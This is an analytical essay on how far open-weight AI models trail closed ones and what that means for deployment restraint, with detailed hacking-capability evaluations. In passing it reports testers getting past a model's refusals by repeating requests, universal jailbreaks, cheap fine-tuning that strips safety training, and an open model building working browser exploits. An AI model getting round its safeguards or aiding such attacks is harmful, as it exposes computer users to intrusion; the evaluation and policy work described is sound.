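# The Best Open-Weight Model as a Limit on What Deployment Restraint Can Achieve

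## Open weights, closed models and the argument from availability

A large trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what output it produces for any input. Training a model is expensive, but its weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model.

Developers differ in whether they release that file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai among the main families. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API) and get the output back, but never hold the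 weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. The strongest models are usually closed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the top performers have consistently been closed.

"Open-weight" means less than "open source", which properly covers the training data and code as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its data. Most open weights carry a licence. Some licences allow nearly any use, while others add conditions, such as requiring hosting businesses above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement. But a licence is a contract, and someone intent on misuse can ignore it.

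### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw it, and little ability to monitor its use. The benefits of openness come from these same properties. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and a researcher can inspect its internal workings.

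Publishing a model's weights is permanent. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering the file, but it cannot revoke the copies that people already hold and can pass to others. The developer of a closed model can patch it or take it offline if it discovers a danger after release.

The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model. When someone runs it on a private machine, the developer has no log of their activity and no account to suspend. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a partial exception, since many users rent open models from hosting platforms, and a platform that knows which models it serves can do some policing itself.

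Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Filters and monitors run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the released weights. The weights do retain the model's training to decline harmful requests, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several experiments in which researchers did this, including one that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Few users need to do this themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of ready-made versions without guardrails. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable protection because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never had, although a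 user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use.

Open and closed models differ in degree. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Those companies can fix the vulnerabilities. The largest open models, meanwhile, require substantial hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to do most of the tampering at the frontier. They add that one such group can publish its altered version for everyone else.

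### Forms of deployment restraint

A developer that could release a model, or some capability of a model, has several ways of holding back.

The mildest form of restraint is to offer the model to everyone and train it to refuse certain requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused hacking exercises that AISI set it, mostly in reverse engineering. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

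A filter is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that reads what the user sends or what the model answers and blocks material that breaks the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic use filters, and can also monitor traffic and cut off particular users. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives China's People's Liberation Army as an example of a user they could shut out. A company can tighten these safeguards as a model grows more dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set stronger safeguards for its release.

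Staged access gives vetted users a capability before the general public, or gives it only to them. Z.ai staged access to GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, the company first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights or decide not to release them. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years, to run more safety tests, and released it the next month. Meta, long the best-known Western advocate of open weights, cited "novel safety concerns" in 2025 as a reason to withhold the weights of its most capable future models, though it has since published at least one newer model, Muse Spark Open. Developers can also delay or withhold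 weights for commercial reasons, so either decision is weak evidence of caution by itself.

V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss are open-weight models. Their developers had to exercise nearly all their restraint before publishing the weights, because afterwards they had almost no control over how the models were used. The developer of a closed model can loosen or tighten its safeguards for as long as it offers the model.

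### The floor argument

Take any one capability, say finding flaws in software, and ask how much of it the best open-weight model of the day provides. That level is the floor: what anybody can have without a company's permission. Whatever closed models can do beyond it is their lead. The floor argument says that a closed developer gains little from restraint in the region below the floor. Its steps are these:

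1. A model as capable as the developer's own, for the purpose in question, is already free to download.
2. People who want to misuse that capability will use the downloadable model.
3. So guarding one's own model prevents little harm.
4. Guarding it costs sales.
5. So restraint below the floor is not worth its price.

The second premise depends on what changes when a model's weights are published. A downloaded model has no filter and no staff reading its logs, so a careful criminal has reason to prefer it even when a closed model is equally good. An invented example shows how the third step follows. Suppose a hundred people would use a company's model to break into computers, and its safeguards stop all of them. If ninety-five then download an equivalent model and carry on, the safeguards have prevented misuse by only five. Even if the safeguards work perfectly, then, the argument requires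 only that most of the people they turn away can use another model.

Besides lost subscriptions, the fourth premise covers the computing power that safeguards use and the honest customers they turn away. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer has trouble telling a legitimate search from a malicious one. A security firm whose requests are repeatedly refused may switch to a rival with fewer safeguards or download an open-weight model.

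The argument also extends to agreements among developers. If the leading closed developers all promised to withhold some capability, or to release it only behind strong safeguards, their pact would bind only the companies that signed it. A developer elsewhere could still publish weights, and even if every developer in the world signed, the models already released would stay in circulation. On this view, a deployment agreement cannot lower the floor set by the best open-weight model. If members withhold capabilities below that floor, they lose sales as customers go elsewhere, which is known as leakage. The limited reach of such agreements is widely accepted, but people draw different conclusions from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that open-weight models cross borders and resist control by any single developer, and treats this as a reason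 for countries to manage the risks together.

### Where the argument comes from and who uses it

The argument grew out of a different dispute, over whether developers should publish weights at all. Kapoor and colleagues complained in early 2024 that critics of open models listed harms without asking how many of them would happen anyway. They proposed to assess *marginal risk*, which is how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. Absolute risk is the total, with no baseline subtracted. An open model that repeats facts from Wikipedia about a very dangerous pathogen may add very little to the danger.

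Kapoor and colleagues assess the marginal risk of open models in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, presents evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In two trial analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws with models of Llama 2's generation. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person.

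They also stated the method's limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle a release decision alone. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It can show that several companies need to coordinate, but it cannot get them to do so.

The idea of marginal risk had appeared shortly before in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and the NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, soon used it to frame its July 2024 report on open weights. The floor argument uses the same method but reverses the comparison. In 2024 the question was what an open release would add to a baseline that included closed models, whereas now a closed developer asks what its own release would add to a baseline set by the open model.

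Closed developers use the argument in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, consider risk relative to rivals' models. Advocates of open models use the argument to defend publication. The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, for example, argued that there was little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk above the existing baseline. Williams and colleagues fear that judging risk against rivals' models will erode safety standards, and Özcan and colleagues object that a baseline of existing models is a "moving target".

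### Four questions inside one argument

The five steps depend on different kinds of fact, and a person can accept some steps and reject others.

Testers can measure how high the floor is, but only for one capability at a time. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills, and it warns against applying that figure to other abilities. The floor also rises with every strong open release, so if the first premise is false of a model in March, it can become true by September.

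Two models that score the same on capability tests can still pose different risks, because they may differ in how many people use them, how much hardware they need and what safeguards surround them. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI told The Next Web that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The second premise also applies only to deliberate misuse, not to accidents such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to someone who meant no harm and never thought of downloading a different model.

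Cheap downloadable models have put competitive pressure on closed developers since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, but that does not establish how much business a company loses because of its safeguards rather than its prices. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers. Competition may also weaken safeguards directly, if each company relaxes its own because another already has.

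The argument does not apply above the floor, because a closed developer that withholds a capability no open model yet has is withholding something people cannot download. AISI describes the interval before open models catch up as preparation time for those who defend computer systems, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly refers to a "defender's window". How much there is to govern above the floor depends on the size of the closed developers' lead, which public models may understate. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), an essay by an employee of a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the models the leading laboratories keep for internal use are far ahead of anything downloadable and are probably pulling further away.

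## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time, measured by how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight model is today. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts calculate the gap.

### Calculating a lag

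To measure the lag, the analyst picks a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which every model is scored) or an index that combines several benchmarks. Suppose an open model scores $S$ and its developer publishes the weights on date $D$. The analyst finds $T$, the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored $S$ or more. The lag at release is $D - T$.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for the main open models since May 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The latest leader in the series is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

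After that, the lag grew by a day every day. By 3 December nobody had published a stronger open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag will keep growing until the next strong open release shortens it again. The average lag over every day of the year is therefore longer than the average on release days alone.

The choice of $D$ matters too. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from then would give 52 days. The release date of the weights is the right one here, because a model that only its developer can serve does not raise the floor.

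The other common measure is the gap in points on a single date. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The point gap can grow while the lag stays the same, because the lag doesn't depend on how far closed models have advanced since $T$. Had Fable 5.2 scored 450, the point gap would have been 113 and the lag still 93 days. Something similar happened in June 2026. Using another Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 51 points, while Claude Fable 5, then about a week old, scored 60.

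Points need a unit before they mean anything. The index Raschka used is an estimate from item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Psychologists developed that theory to score exams. It assigns each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and in its simplest form the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

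The analyst fits the model abilities and task difficulties to the whole table of results at once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses this form, scaled so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

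### Estimates of the general lag

The research group Epoch AI maintains the most widely quoted measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so no single one can cover a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to estimate model ability and benchmark difficulty together on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

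In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. Epoch measured how long open models took to reach each score closed models had reached, and counted an open model as having caught up when the difference was not statistically significant. The lag varied a great deal, and for a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model.

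Epoch AI's next estimate covers January to late May 2026 and uses a different method. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. On average, open models trailed by four months and 8 points on the index. Scores on the index are noisy, so the measured lag depends heavily on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model Epoch lists from April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

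The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The two estimates cover different periods and use different procedures, and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval.

Raschka's series lists how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Ergo was the best American open model, but it did not raise the capability of the best open model available, because anyone could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

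CAISI estimates longer lags. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about level with GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the next leading open model, released on 16 June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. CAISI compares American with Chinese models, but its results also apply here because the leading Chinese models it tested were open and the leading American ones were closed.

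The longest estimates come from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private (their questions are not openly available). The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

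### Why the numbers disagree

A model's measured lag can differ substantially between tests. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about six months behind on CAISI's, because it was matched with GPT-5.4 on the first and GPT-5.2 on the second. Kimi K3.1 Pro only tied with Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. But Willison reported that it scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53 on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, where only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58. Its lag on that index would be measured from the release of Opus 5.5.

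In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with o1-preview on their own selection of reasoning benchmarks. R1's composite score was 12 points below o1-preview's, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

Private tests consistently give longer lags than public ones, most likely because developers of open models tune more heavily to public tests. Choice of benchmark does not explain such a consistent difference. A developer can build training exercises that closely imitate a well-known benchmark, and questions circulating online can end up in the training data. Both raise scores faster than the underlying ability.

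CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can change the measured lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI, using a list of tests it had fixed in advance, found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more on a private programming test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software faults, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

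Some of the discrepancy may have other causes. Several public tests are now easy enough that scores bunch together near the top. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, for example, both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. A few supposedly private tests have also been partly exposed to developers of closed models, which would raise those models' scores. These are reasons to treat ten months as a high estimate. They do not invalidate CAISI's result, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

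The gap is also wider on long and unfamiliar tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Elsewhere, Interconnects describes open models as weaker over long stretches of text, so people using them as agents have to clear the working memory and start afresh more often. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite of agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on an unusual test of visual reasoning that involves judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

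The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla used METR's data to calculate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months on Mozilla's fit, so this lead lets them take on tasks about 1.7 times as long. The difference hardly matters for jobs of an hour or two, which both kinds of model can do, but it matters for jobs of eight to twelve hours, which were near the limit for closed models in that analysis. Epoch AI's index shows a comparable gap, which Mozilla put at 5 points on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length when the index launched. By the same rule, Epoch's earlier average gap of 8 points would make the closed models' tasks about three times as long.

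### Closed models that nobody outside has tested

All these figures count from a closed model's public release, but its developer had the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues put the interval between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. They estimate about 114 days for the Anthropic model that became Fable 5, assuming its training finished in mid-February 2026. Ergo took 175 days to match Fable 5 counting from its public release, and 289 days counting from the assumed end of its training.

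Deployment restraint therefore makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. If a closed developer holds back a finished model for three months, $T$ moves three months later and the measured lag shrinks by three months, even though open models are no better. If the developer never releases its best model, the measured gap in points shrinks too. Epoch lists this as one reason its estimate may be too small.

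To compare what each side has in its laboratories, the public lag should be increased by less than closed developers' full release delay, because open developers also finish models before they publish them. Nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to calculate the correction. The floor argument doesn't need it, because criminals can use only models that are available, so the public lag is what matters. Internal models matter for how much closed developers could still withhold.

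### The forecast for 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, forecast when open-weight models would catch up with closed ones. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit, when extended, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

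Dborin did not believe that open models were catching up, and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over the whole period. Much of the apparent convergence came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

On 3 December, the date of Dborin's projection, Raschka's count put open models 93 days and 31 points behind closed ones on the Progress Index. Dborin had extrapolated a different index, the Intelligence Index, but the projection was wrong there too. Opus 5.5 had outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index by 23 October, so the best open model was at least 41 days behind by 3 December.

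Other attempts to find a trend contradict one another, so the evidence does not support a forecast in either direction. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and report that open models caught each era's first leading closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But three eras are very few data points, and the researchers chose new benchmarks for each. The 17-benchmark comparison instead found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

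### A range to work with

For general capability, four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lag. The lower end suits tasks that resemble public benchmarks, where Epoch estimates four months, Mozilla 4.4 and Dborin five. The upper end suits tasks that a developer could not have prepared a model for. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months are the best evidence for these tasks because CAISI ran the models itself and kept some of its questions private. The lag on a public index can drop to about two months just after a strong open release, as it did in November 2026, and the lag on some private tests may reach ten.

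The range of four to eight months describes past lags. A closed developer deciding today whether to withhold something needs to know when an open model will match it, and the range is a good guide to that only if open developers keep up their recent pace. The range is also an average across skills, and the lag varies between them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking within the range, while Dborin found a lag of only a month or two in coding.

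## What the floor already offers in hacking and biology

Companies usually withhold or guard a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Each ability has its own floor, and a general index can badly misstate it. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That was within two points of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners since April 2026. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. A company that judged the hacking floor by the science score would wrongly conclude that it had nothing left to protect.

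No fixed correction turns a general lag into a hacking lag. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind closed models overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found the opposite, with a lag of four months on its general index in May 2026 and six to seven months on its hacking index that October.

### AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI published its first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it considered candidates for the lead when they came out, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

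AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than a decade. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could include older models. The full suite, run with a much larger token limit, produced the same pairings.

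A real intrusion takes many steps, and each depends on the ones before. AISI tests whether models can carry one out on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, starting with access to the network.

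On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models in hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, any developer that makes its open model a better general-purpose agent will also raise the hacking floor, even without training it on security.

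Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 raised the floor within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The range has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built attack path. The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack.

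AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But AISI does not treat that narrowing as a forecast. GLM-5.2 at best matched closed models from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and open models might take longer to repeat them. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, though, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

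The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one range attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help if a model succeeds occasionally, as K3 did, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

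### How the other estimates compare

CAISI used different tasks and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it also found that the closest closed model was Opus 4.6. This agreement makes four months a fairly solid estimate of GLM-5.2's lag on tests of separate skills. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of the day. On hard hacking exercises, it scored 39%, while Opus 4.8 scored 48%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%.

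Barry's longer estimate is for a later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. It comes from Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the general index restricted to hacking. When Epoch introduced the Cyber ECI in June, the index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested whether models could build exploits (code that uses a flaw to make software do something it should not). Open models are weakest at this, so the choice of benchmarks could explain much of the difference between Barry's longer estimate and the four months estimated by AISI and CAISI. The longer estimate is therefore not good evidence that the gap widened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

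One unusually strong closed model can also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An open developer that kept improving at its old rate would fall further behind when such a model came out.

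### Matching a closed model on one test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from further training after the expensive initial stage. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), compares it with several rivals on three hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
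|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score, %) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (score, %) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

The card marks the Fable 5 results "w/ fallback" without explaining the term, so they may not show that model's full ability.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which it described as a test of finding known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 did match the best public closed models on CyberGym, but the test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. All eight models on Z.ai's card scored between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by only a point on CyberGym but by almost 16 points on ExploitBench.

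CyberGym is also easier than finding a flaw from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must write code that crashes the program. Epoch considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that scores are about as high as they can usefully go, and knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. There is some evidence that open models could already help find flaws before GLM-5.3. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program, though, so the claim does not show that those models match Mythos.

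The gap is much clearer in exploitation. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far each model gets towards taking control. Fable 5 scored nearly 24 points higher than GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, which covers more kinds of software, Fable 5 solved almost twice as many tasks.

Even an ExploitBench percentage can mislead because the benchmark awards partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, so Kimi K3 was much less than a third as useful to an attacker as they were.

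A closed developer that claims an open model already "matches" its own should specify the task. In August 2026 the claim was true for reproducing crashes from a description, but not for turning flaws into working attacks. A company that refused to help reproduce crashes was therefore withholding something people could download, but refusing to help build attacks still withheld a capability that open models couldn't match.

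That lead had shrunk quickly. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in CAISI's set-up than in Z.ai's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also judged GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a reason to emphasise the danger of open rivals.

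Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores for exploitation. Independent tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

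### An attack on current software

A lag does not measure how much damage an open model can do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on software in use at the time. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce successful attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to obtain a file from their computer.

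Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. It spent about $100,000 more on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues reported an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used against the latest versions of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

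The Firefox result matters more for the floor argument than whether the lag is a few months longer or shorter, because an open model six to seven months behind on Epoch's index could still break into a browser with around 200 million users. GLM-5.3 may no longer set the floor. Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in November, might be stronger at this kind of hacking.

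### Biology

CAISI's evidence is much thinner on biology than on hacking. It tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but in biology it tested only the model's willingness to answer questions. It asked several models a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded whether they answered and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

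CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so a fluent, detailed but wrong answer counts as full compliance. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 has weak biological safeguards, but not how high the biological floor is.

Two of CAISI's general science tests include some biology. GLM-5.2 was almost level with the closed models on GPQA Diamond, and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 74.5% while they scored between 79% and 83%. These results suggest that open models have nearly caught up in general scientific knowledge. But both tests also cover physics and chemistry, and neither measures whether a model can plan laboratory work or diagnose a failed experiment.

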